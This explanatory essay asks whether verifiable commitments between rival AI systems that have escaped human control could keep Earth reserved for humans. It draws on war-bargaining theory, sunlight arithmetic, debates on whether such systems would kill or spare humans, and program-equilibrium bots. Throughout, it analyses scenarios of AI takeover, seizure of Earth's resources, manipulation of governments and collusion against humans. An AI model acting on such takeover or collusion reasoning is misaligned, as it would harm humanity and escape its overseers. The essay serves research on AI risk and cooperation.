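# Could Verifiable Commitments Between AI Systems Make an Earth Reserve Self-Enforcing?

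## What is an Earth reserve, and why is it hard to promise one?

An Earth reserve is an arrangement in which rival, very powerful AI systems leave Earth and human holdings to humans and use only resources elsewhere. It sets only what is off limits, so the systems may divide the rest of space by agreement or fight over it. The idea comes up in discussions of a future in which several AI systems have escaped human control and none has beaten the others. Humans could not then force the systems to spare them, so much would depend on whether the systems could make a promise and keep it. States have a poor record with such promises. Some researchers think AI systems could do better, because one program can inspect another more closely than one government can inspect another.

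### What the promise would cover

The parties to the promise are the AI systems. Each gives up Earth's matter and energy and the freedom to act on the people who live there. Humans benefit from the promise but don't have to sign it, and in the cases that matter most they have little to offer in return and cannot punish a breach by force.

Humans hold the planet's surface, crust, seas and air. They also own satellites and may come to own stations on the Moon or Mars. They depend on the sunlight that reaches Earth, and they govern themselves. A reserve would need to cover all of these, because AI systems could get around one that left any of them out.

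Landing machines on Earth without human consent is the clearest breach, and mining the crust or the seabed is nearly as clear. Shading the Sun is harder to classify. A system that built enough solar collectors close to the Sun could freeze Earth without coming near it, so the reserve has to protect Earth's sunlight as well as a region of space. A system could also take control of Earth without moving anything across a boundary, by using bribery, blackmail or tailored persuasion to control every government ministry.

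These last two cases also need thresholds, such as how much dimming is too much and whether advice counts as steering if a government asked for it. Vague terms cause trouble in any treaty, especially when the parties want a machine to apply them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, doubts that simple automatic devices could represent most of the contracts worth having.

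Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, make a similar division of the universe as a moral proposal. They suggest preserving Earth and some region around it for humans and other Earth life, and transforming the rest of the reachable cosmos into whatever has the greatest moral value. Their main argument is that the compromise requires either side to give up very little. The Milky Way has between 100 billion and a trillion stars, and the universe has about as many galaxies, so people who want to remake the cosmos could give up the whole Solar System, perhaps the whole galaxy, and still have nearly everything. Baum and Owe leave open where the boundary runs and what to do on either side of it. They find forerunners in earlier books, including Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1998), where superior beings pursue their goals away from Earth. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), by contrast,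 the AIs take Earth and the inner Solar System, and humans have to move outward. The final version of the paper appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2026, and Baum calls it "a rough proposal" in a personal list of works, *Publications*.

The proposal concerns what humans should do with the cosmos if they get the chance. The conflict it considers is among humans, who might go to war over the plan, and one variant gives each human faction its own wedge of space to shape by its own values. It doesn't cover rival AI systems that might each want Earth. Baum and Owe concede in a footnote that a failure to maintain the boundary could destroy the value on Earth too, but they don't discuss it further, and for an Earth reserve that failure is the whole problem.

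### Why rivals break deals that they all want

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on others' choices, has terms for this problem. A player is anyone who chooses, and *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that the theory works equally well for people, households, firms, countries and AI agents. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

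These definitions give a discouraging result in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each decide whether to keep an Earth reserve or breach it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and A's are listed first.

| | B keeps the reserve | B breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the reserve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaches it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the reserve, A gets 4 by breaching and 3 by keeping it. If B breaches, A gets 2 by breaching and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaching whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is that both breach and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept the reserve. Earth might not tempt such systems this strongly, since it is a tiny part of what they could reach. The table leaves out human losses because humans are not players in the game.

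A commitment problem occurs when a deal that all parties want fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot rule that out now. The standard account comes from the study of war. War destroys things, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes miss it. Part of his answer is that they hide and misstate their strength. The other part is that two states may know each other's motives perfectly and still fail to settle, because neither can trust the other to uphold the deal.

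Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated meetings make cooperation possible in many other games, but not in this one, because a dead player cannot retaliate in the next round. In the version with states, peace is not self-enforcing when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if a state wins with probability 0.7 when it attacks and 0.3 when it is attacked, the advantage is 0.4, and no division of the stakes will hold unless war would cost the two sides together at least 40% of the value of the stakes. Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many real wars, and thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse.

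A more common difficulty arises when one state is growing stronger. It would like to promise its neighbour that it will not exploit its future strength, but once it is strong, it can decide again whether to keep that promise. The neighbour, which is in relative decline, may therefore attack while it still can. Fearon argues that it does so less because it fears a later attack than because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite the hypothesis that German worries about Russia's growth helped cause the First World War, which a credible Russian promise not to expand its influence might have prevented.

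Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism explains both cases. In Powell's model, two parties divide a pie in each period. Either can fight to lock in a share of the current pie and all later ones, but fighting destroys part of them. To avoid a fight, a party that is weak now but will soon be strong must offer its rival at least what the rival could lock in by fighting today. It can give up the whole current pie, but it can't credibly promise to take less of the later pies than its future strength could win. If the current pie plus what would be left of the later ones is worth less to the rival than fighting now, the rival fights. In general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save.

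For very patient parties, Powell's condition for war reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war. First-strike advantages fit the same pattern, because a party that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to shoot first, which shifts power toward that opponent.

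In an Earth reserve agreement, humans are the party losing bargaining power, and their loss could be about as steep as any in history. An AI system that still needs humans for chips, electricity and launch sites might offer to leave Earth alone forever, and might mean it. Once it no longer needs them, whether it keeps the promise depends only on what it wants then. Rival AI systems face the same problem with each other if one grows faster than the rest.

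### What states can do about it

States have several ways to make promises firmer. A treaty records the promise and makes a breach easier to identify, but a later government can leave it or ignore it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from claiming the Moon or the planets as territory, lets any party withdraw with a year's notice. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind the next as a source of the commitment problem, and notes that arbitration helps only if the loser cannot refuse the ruling.

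A tripwire makes the response to an attack automatic, or close to it. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the leadership. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to turn back. But the people who run such a device can dismantle it before it is triggered. Tripwires also suit threats of destruction much better than promises of restraint, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* says of simple automatic mechanisms in general.

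Other devices make a party lose something if it changes its mind. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists moving first, incurring sunk costs and destroying one's own options, and treats reputation as collateral that a cheat would forfeit. A firm can build a plant that is useless for anything but the promised product, and an army can spend so much on mobilising troops that recalling them makes no sense. But the firm and the army can still change course, and a loss that deters them today may not deter them once they have more to gain. Reputation also becomes a weaker deterrent as the stakes rise. A party that expects to eliminate its rivals has few future dealings to protect, so its honesty when the stakes are low is poor evidence of how it will act when they are high.

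States have sometimes gone further and set up an authority over themselves. The American states gave a federal government control of the armed forces, and the members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty. But members can still try to leave. Eleven American states tried to secede in 1860 and 1861, and it took a war to keep them in. Britain left the European Union in 2020 through a procedure in the Union's own treaty. The great powers have no such authority over them. Under all these devices, somebody in office can still change the decision, though in a federation they may have to fight to do so.

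### What AI systems might do differently

The case for AI systems, in its strongest form, is that nobody need keep that power, because an AI system's decision procedure can be copied, read and fixed. A government's actions in ten years will depend on people who may change their minds, lose office or die, and rivals can't inspect those people's intentions. An AI system's conduct comes from a program and a large set of stored numbers, called weights. A rival could hold an exact copy and read it, or run it in invented situations, including ones where the system would benefit from betrayal. Later, the rival could check that the system in operation still matches the copy.

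Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* sketches how founders might fix an institution in place. They would give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of its weights in several places in case some were destroyed, and reload the original to check later versions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that programs can be transparent to one another in a way humans cannot, and can cooperate where classical game theory predicts that they will not. A stable arrangement of this sort is called a program equilibrium.

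If the claim is right, it removes only one assumption from Powell's model, that the parties can't bind themselves to future conduct. Power still shifts, and the stronger side could still take more by force. But a party that can bind itself can promise the other side a share of future benefits that its later strength would otherwise let it keep. It can therefore offer enough that the other side would gain nothing by fighting.

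The contrast with governments is less sharp than the slogan suggests, because laws and contracts are public too. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) models institutions as programs that others can read, and notes that earlier work used such models mainly to represent commitments between human institutions, such as legal contracts. The difference is that officials can disregard a constitution, while a computer that works properly runs the program it has. Even so, being able to read a program doesn't guarantee being able to predict what it will do. The same paper shows that even a single game between fully specified programs can have a quite counterintuitive outcome.

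A more serious doubt is whether powerful AI systems would be readable at all. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that systems built by methods like today's may be as opaque as brains. Humans, who share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living together, might even be better at credible honesty than AI systems with separate origins. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual transparency between programs had yet to find practical applications. The strong claim therefore describes what software permits in principle, and applying it to the kind of software that would make the promise requires separate evidence.

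### Four questions and two kinds of agreement

Discussions of AI commitment often conflate four questions that can have different answers. One is whether an AI system wants to make the promise. Researchers who study war can mostly assume that each side does, because each gains from the other's restraint. But much of the gain from an Earth reserve goes to humans, and AI systems that are very good at binding themselves might instead commit to an agreed partition, in which they divide Earth between themselves without fighting.

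A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe, because breaking it would be impossible or against the promiser's interests. To make one, a system must be able to do something now that makes it keep the promise later. A system may be sincere but have no way to bind itself, or it may bind itself but be unable to show that it has. For example, the Soviet Dead Hand system could deter only those who knew of it, and the Soviet authorities said little about it to outsiders. A commitment is verifiable if another party can check by inspection that it is binding, without taking the promiser's word. Rival AI systems might be able to verify commitments that humans cannot, and *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* largely sets aside whether AI systems could commit credibly to humans.

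The promise also has to last. A system might pass every inspection and then hand over to a successor, meaning a later version, a copy or a separate system that acts in its place. If the promise does not cover successors, the inspections show very little about whether it will be kept.

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without an outside authority forcing them to. The gunslingers have no self-enforcing peace, so they need a sheriff. When an agreement depends on an enforcer, the parties comply because a stronger body would punish them if they didn't, so the agreement is only as reliable as that body.

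Commitment by code falls somewhere between the two. A system that has truly fixed its own program cannot break its promise, so its preferences matter earlier, when it decides whether to adopt that program. The agreement is self-enforcing in the relevant sense if each system, knowing which programs the others will run, would still choose the program that binds it. Rivals could also design a joint enforcer, a new AI system that polices their agreement. In that case, the decision to build the enforcer and leave it running has to be self-enforcing.

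## Would an Earth reserve hold without any binding commitment?

Rival AI systems would not need to bind themselves if leaving Earth alone already suited each of them. Earth is small, so a system that could use the rest of the Solar System would give up very little by sparing it. But the temptation to use Earth would be stronger before the system had built industry across space, because nearly all industry would still be on Earth.

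### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. With R = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, Earth's share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A system might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting collectors that catches nearly all of its light. Leaving Earth lit would then cost it roughly that fraction of its income.

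The true sacrifice would be somewhat larger. Earth moves and the Sun is a disc, not a point, so collectors near the Sun would have to leave a wider gap, although others farther out could catch the light that missed Earth. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum copy of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, noted that heat is also a problem. A swarm gives off the energy it absorbs as infrared, so Earth could receive a similar amount of heat from the swarm on top of its usual sunlight. The system would have to direct that heat elsewhere or shield the planet. Another commenter pointed out that the resources of the reachable universe vastly exceed one star's output, which shrinks Earth's share by a further factor of perhaps 10²⁰.

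### Why a tiny cost might still be too much

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the size of space does not make Earth safe. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. Similarly, a system that cares about nothing on Earth does better by taking the light, even if the gain is slight.

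The gains from trade may not be enough to protect an Earth reserve. By the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. Yudkowsky argues that this principle assumes both parties go on existing. It doesn't show that humans would make more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses, for example, could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

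Some capable systems leave gains untaken. One commenter cited HexHex, a program trained to win the board game Hex, whose developers struggled to make it finish off games it was already sure to win. Yudkowsky argues that even if some systems are this easygoing, companies will keep building more driven ones because they are more profitable, and an easygoing system might itself build a driven successor. A single system that wants the last of the sunlight is enough to break a reserve among rivals.

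Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that burning living matter early as fuel would let an AI think, build or launch probes sooner. An earlier start would let it reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries them permanently out of reach. Soares also argues that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them may be easier than policing them.

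Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the sunlight Earth receives in ten days, which a complete Dyson swarm would collect in under half a millisecond. Burning the biosphere would therefore help mainly at the start, while energy is still scarce.

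### Would slight regard for humans be enough?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the AI system is completely indifferent to humans. He notes that if a system cared about them, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that even a very faint preference for sparing humans could be enough. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping Earth habitable would slow its expansion by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and on many other causes that bring them no profit.

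Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reaches similar figures. It estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and that preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of long-run resources. It gives about a 70% chance that AI systems that had taken over would have some small motive to keep humans alive and that this would be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing them. One commenter put the chance of even slight regard at no more than 10 to 15%. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI would most likely consume Earth for resources. These are all judgements about minds that nobody has yet observed, and they differ too much for a reserve to depend on either side being right.

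Slight regard might also protect much less than a reserve would. Redwood Research observes that a system could keep humans in shelters while it boiled the oceans, or store their minds as software using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Humanity would survive in some form either way, but it would lose Earth. A system that can have a faint wish to respect weaker beings can also have a faint wish to dominate them, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected.

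Competition weakens the case further. If every system accepts a month's delay, each loses very little, but a system that waits alone may fall behind. Suppose two equal rivals each double their industry every month (an invented rate), and one pauses for a month to protect Earth. The other ends up twice as large. If they later divide space in proportion to their industry, the one that paused gets a third instead of a half, so it loses a sixth of the total. If both had paused, they would have lost less than a billionth.

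Christiano thought that conflict of this kind between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because one system might quickly gain a decisive lead. In that case, the winner would have no rivals to restrain it. Redwood Research also lists cases where slight regard for humans would not be enough: AI systems might fail to coordinate in an industrial race, be too impatient to accept a delay, or never get round to acting on such a minor wish.

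### An economic case for restraint

A system with no regard for humans might still spare them if taking everything would leave it worse off than trading. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a system that gives human welfare no weight but wants something humans produce, such as zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than from the theft itself, the system expects punishment and buys.

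Thompson then removes the humans' advantages one at a time. When the system is too strong to punish, humans may still be able to move their production to a rival's territory. The system can steal everything now and get less later, or skim a moderate amount indefinitely. Let S be its income from stealing everything in the first period, s its income in each period after that, and T its income per period from skimming. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of income next period. Skimming is at least as good when

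δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the system skims whenever δ is at least 0.5. The same inequality applies when humans cannot leave, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards. A patient system would tax them as a far-sighted autocrat would. Even a system with only one chance to steal might do better by paying humans in advance, because they could otherwise refuse to produce more than they need to survive.

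Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither impose sanctions nor leave and the AI system is short-sighted. Thompson expects an AI system that can back itself up to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan.

The result depends on the system continuing to want human output. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, but Yudkowsky stresses the limits of that principle. If machines can produce more zinc than humans can from the same land and energy, a patient system has more reason to replace the humans, because it will benefit from the extra output for longer. Exit can also fail. Thompson allows that AI systems might collude, and if they had divided the planet among themselves, humans would have no better territory to move to.

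Even where the model works, it doesn't produce an Earth reserve, which requires the AI system to leave humans' property and government alone. In the repeated versions of the model, once the system is too strong to punish, it skims from humans or taxes them, and Thompson accepts that it might enslave them while keeping them healthy enough to work. The model's account of punishment carries over best, with rival AI systems taking the place of the human government.

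### When would the threat of punishment be enough?

Suppose that a system gains G by breaching the reserve. With probability p, its rivals see the breach and punish it, and the punishment costs it L. A system that cares only about its expected resources will abstain if

G ≤ p × L.

Yudkowsky's argument covers the case in which p × L is zero, so any gain is worth taking. Christiano's reply in effect adds a term to the right-hand side for whatever value the system places on humans.

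In the late period, when a system already collects most of the Sun's light, G is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of solar income. A 1% chance of losing 1% of that income is an expected loss of 10⁻⁴ of it, more than 200,000 times G. The reserve would therefore hold even if rivals were poor at detecting breaches and punished them mildly.

In the early period, Earth has almost all the chip factories, power stations and launch sites, and the AI systems run in data centres there. To keep the reserve, they would have to buy or rent what they need from humans until they could build elsewhere. Later, a system that already controls half of all resources might be able to seize the other half. If G and L are measured as shares of all the resources at stake at the time, G is then one half, and p × L must be at least one half to deter it. Even a punishment that would destroy the system completely (L = 1) deters it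 only if the chance of punishment is at least 50%. The table compares these cases with the race described above.

| Situation | Gain from a breach | Chance of punishment needed if it takes 1% | Chance needed if it takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late: taking Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Race: refusing a month's pause | 1/6 | No chance is high enough | 17% |
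| Early: seizing half of all industry | 1/2 | No chance is high enough | 50% |

The early case is worse than it appears in the table because p falls as G rises. A system that has just seized half of the world's industry can use it to fight off punishment. Fearon and Powell describe this first-strike problem in wars between states.

Binding commitments therefore matter most in the early period, when ordinary deterrence is weakest. A comment thread under Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, makes the related point that a system gives up Earth's sunlight only late, while most of its expected loss from keeping humans alive comes before it has become very capable.

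Nobody knows how long the early period would last. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, quotes a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI systems could develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they begin inventing technology far faster than humans. Epoch AI responds that people should think harder about what building a Dyson sphere would take. If it took decades, the reserve would have to hold for decades while AI systems had a large temptation to break it.

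### Why would a rival punish a breach that harms only humans?

The calculation so far assumes that somebody will impose the loss L. In Thompson's model, the victim punishes only when it would lose less by punishing than by putting up with the harm. If a breach harms only humans, a rival AI system loses nothing by ignoring it, so even a small loss from punishing would deter the rival unless it expects to gain from the fight.

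Early on, rivals would have their own reason to oppose a breach, because a system that seized half of Earth's industry would threaten them too. But they would care about the shift in power rather than the people living on Earth, so the system could perhaps satisfy them by offering each a share of the planet. Late in the process, taking Earth's sunlight would hardly affect the balance of power between rivals, so a very small penalty would deter a breach, but perhaps nobody would bother to impose it.

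Some rivals might care slightly about humans, but they would have to care more to fight for humans than to leave them alone. A system willing to give up a billionth of its income for humans would leave them Earth's sunlight, which is about half that amount. If it also wants to deter an equally large rival that does not care about humans, and has a 1% chance of detecting a breach, the penalty must take at least 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the rival's income. If the punisher loses one unit of income for every unit the rival loses, punishing would take about 45 times what it was willing to give up. If detection were certain, punishing would take less than it was willing to give up.

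Guive Assadi, who favours giving AI systems property rights, offers a more selfish motive. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he argues that AI systems which own property would have reason not to steal from humans, because the theft would make all property less secure. In *The case for AI property rights*, he compares such systems to Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who became a dissident only when the Nazi regime began to target members of his own congregation. An AI system that saw humans lose their property might likewise fear that it would be next, and defend the humans to protect itself.

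This works only if the systems can't easily tell an attack on humans from an attack on one another. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, points out that human law gives other animals few protections beyond those that suit human tastes, and that nobody respected the property rights of dodos. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay considers a future in which AI systems produce everything while humans live on income from ownership or taxes. The AI systems would then only need to coordinate to cut the humans out, which probably wouldn't be hard, because "AI property only" is a simple rule and each system could be confident that the rule would protect it. *On Owning Galaxies* adds that an advanced AI could get humans to sign legally binding agreements giving up their property, and rivals who cared about property rights might then see no breach to punish.

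The systems could agree to punish any rival that failed to punish a breach, but they would need a reason to make that agreement and to keep it. A binding commitment would solve the problem of keeping it, because a system that had fixed its response in advance would punish an attack on Earth even if it preferred to do nothing when the attack came.

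## How can programs that read each other's code keep a promise?

An AI system could fix its response to a breach in advance by handing the decision to a program and letting its rival read that program. Economists and computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s and have found several short programs that make mutual restraint stable in a single encounter, without reputation or an outside enforcer. These programs check the other side in different ways, so they have different weaknesses.

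### The Earth game

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each choose once whether to respect Earth or seize it. I've invented numbers for what each outcome is worth to them. If both respect Earth, each gets 100. If only one seizes it, that system gets 101 and the other, now facing a stronger rival, gets 99. If both try to seize it, they fight, and each gets 99.5.

| | B respects | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
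| **A respects** | 100, 100 | 99, 101 |
| **A seizes** | 101, 99 | 99.5, 99.5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the stakes are small compared with what each system has anyway. Each system gets more by seizing Earth, whether the other holds back (101 rather than 100) or also seizes (99.5 rather than 99). So they fight and get 99.5 each, when both could have had 100. Humans, who again are not players, lose Earth in three of the four cells.

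A one-sided promise doesn't help, because if A binds itself to respect Earth whatever B does, B's best reply is to seize Earth. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes more generally that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Each system's promise has to depend on the other's, which looks circular.

A and B can escape the circle by letting programs that read each other's code choose their moves. In a program game, each submits a program, which receives the other program's source code (its written instructions) and then outputs Respect or Seize. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither A nor B would gain by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the concept to J. V. Howard in 1988 and its fuller formal treatment to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.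 Because A and B are in equilibrium over programs rather than moves, their programs may make moves that they could never sustain if they chose for themselves.

### Matching copies

Tennenholtz's program has one rule: if the other program is identical to this one, respect; otherwise, seize.

If A and B both submit it, the texts match, both programs respect Earth, and each system gets 100. If B submits anything else, the texts don't match, so A's program seizes and B gets at most 99.5. The same is true for A, so neither has a reason to switch.

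The program is fragile because it compares the text of the code, not what the code does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer's comment, which has no effect when the program runs. If B's copy contains one extra comment, or even one extra space, the comparison fails on both sides and the systems fight. They also fight if B writes "if the programs differ, seize; otherwise, respect", although the logic is the same.

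Rivals could avoid this by agreeing on an exact text beforehand, as they would with a treaty. Without that agreement, programs written separately would almost never match. A looser comparison is risky too. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, describes an early tournament of such programs. Many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. He recalls that the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

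### Searching for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will respect Earth when the two meet. If it finds one, it respects Earth too; otherwise, it seizes Earth. Extra spaces and comments in the code make no difference, because they don't change what can be proved about a program's behaviour. The two programs can even be written in different programming languages.

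It is much less obvious that two of these programs would respect Earth. A's program needs a proof about B's, but what B's program does depends on whether it finds a proof about A's. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell report putting this puzzle to about 100 computer science students and faculty members. Around 95% guessed that neither program would find a proof and both would defect.

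Both programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove the claim "if statement S has a proof, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S itself. A consistent system can therefore prove this kind of claim only for the statements it can prove anyway, even though a proof is supposed to guarantee the truth of any statement.

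Applied to the Earth game, the argument goes as follows:

1. A's program respects Earth if it finds a proof that B's program does, and B's respects Earth if it finds a proof that A's does. Anyone can confirm both facts by reading the code.
2. If there is a proof that both programs respect Earth, each program can find the half it needs, and both respect Earth.
3. Steps 1 and 2 therefore prove the claim "if there is a proof that both respect Earth, then both respect Earth".
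4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that both respect Earth.
5. Each program finds the proof and respects Earth.

The theorem's proof avoids the circularity by using a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself and means "if Ψ has a proof, both programs respect Earth". If Ψ had a proof, the programs could use it to derive a proof that both respect Earth, and finding that second proof would make them do so. That is what Ψ means, so this reasoning proves Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs respect Earth.

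A rival can't exploit the proof-searching program as long as the proof system never proves anything false. If the rival seizes, the search finds no proof, the program seizes too, and the rival gets 99.5. A rival does best by respecting Earth in a way that the program can prove, which gets it 100.

A real program cannot search forever for a proof, and no general procedure can decide whether a statement has one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* therefore proves a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a fixed proof length. The two programs can have different limits, provided both are large enough. Checking every possible text in alphabetical order would take impractically long, but the programs can search in any order. Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that programs that try the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

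### Why the more generous program fails

A designer who wanted peace might prefer a program that respects Earth unless it finds a proof that the other program will seize it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* shows that two such programs both seize Earth if their search limits are large. Löb's theorem applies as before, with "seize" in place of "respect". Both kinds of program search for a proof that the other will act a certain way, and act that way themselves if they find one, so the prediction fulfils itself. The suspicious programs end up at peace because they search for a proof that the other will respect Earth.

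The search limit can also change the result. With a limit of ten characters, the generous program can't even prove that an always-seize program will seize, so it respects Earth and loses it to the other program. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and seizes.

In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that when the suspicious program meets the generous one, the suspicious one defects and the generous one cooperates. Nobody had yet worked out whether this was true, even though both programs are only a few lines long and each can read the other in full. Peaceful intentions and readable code therefore wouldn't be enough for rivals negotiating an Earth reserve, who would need to prove how their particular programs behave together.

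The proof-searching program also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, and PrudentBot cooperates with the simpler proof-searching program. But in the Earth game, PrudentBot would seize Earth from a system that had renounced the planet unconditionally. That system, which made the most generous promise to humans, would get 99, and humans would lose Earth to its rival.

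### Simulating the other program

Proofs about a program are hard to find if it is a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives this as a reason to use programs that run each other instead. The obvious rule, to simulate the other program and copy its move, never finishes if both sides use it, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on.

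Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop by having the program respect Earth with a small probability e, without looking at its rival. Otherwise, the program runs its rival's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here, the earlier rounds are only simulated.

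Let e = 0.05. When two of these programs meet, A's program has a 5% chance of respecting Earth immediately. If it doesn't, it runs B's program, which has its own 5% chance of stopping, and so on. The chain contains 1/e = 20 runs on average, counting the first, and has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 100 runs. Eventually, one run stops and returns "respect". Every run above it copies that answer, so both programs always respect Earth and each system gets 100.

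Against a rival that always seizes, the program respects Earth 5% of the time and copies the seizure 95% of the time. The rival gets

0.05 × 101 + 0.95 × 99.5 = 99.575,

which is less than the 100 it would have earned by submitting the same program. The simulating system gets 99.475, slightly less than the 99.5 it would get by always seizing. This is the cost of occasionally respecting Earth without looking.

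A subtler rival can do slightly better than 100. Suppose it seizes at random with probability q. The program sees a simulated rival that draws its own random numbers, so it copies a seizure with probability 0.95q, independently of what the real rival does. The rival's average payoff is

100 + eq − ½(1 − e)q².

With e = 0.05, this reaches its maximum of 100.001 when q is about 5%. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are therefore only a near-equilibrium in this game, because a rival can gain about a thousandth of a point by cheating about one time in twenty. Reducing e to 0.01 cuts the possible gain to about 0.00005 but lengthens the average chain to 100 runs.

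The gap exists because the Earth game is a borderline case. A system gains 1 by seizing Earth from a respectful rival, and a respectful system loses exactly 1 when a rival seizes it. Since the program copies only 95% of seizures, it deters rare ones only if the harm is at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times the gain. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the harm is three times the gain, so any e up to 2/3 gives an exact equilibrium.

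The table shows what a rival would earn against each of the three programs.

| What the rival submits | Against copy matching | Against proof search | Against simulation (e = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same program with a comment added | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Always seize | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.575 |
| Always respect | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Seize 5% of the time at random | 99.025 | 99.025 | 100.001 |

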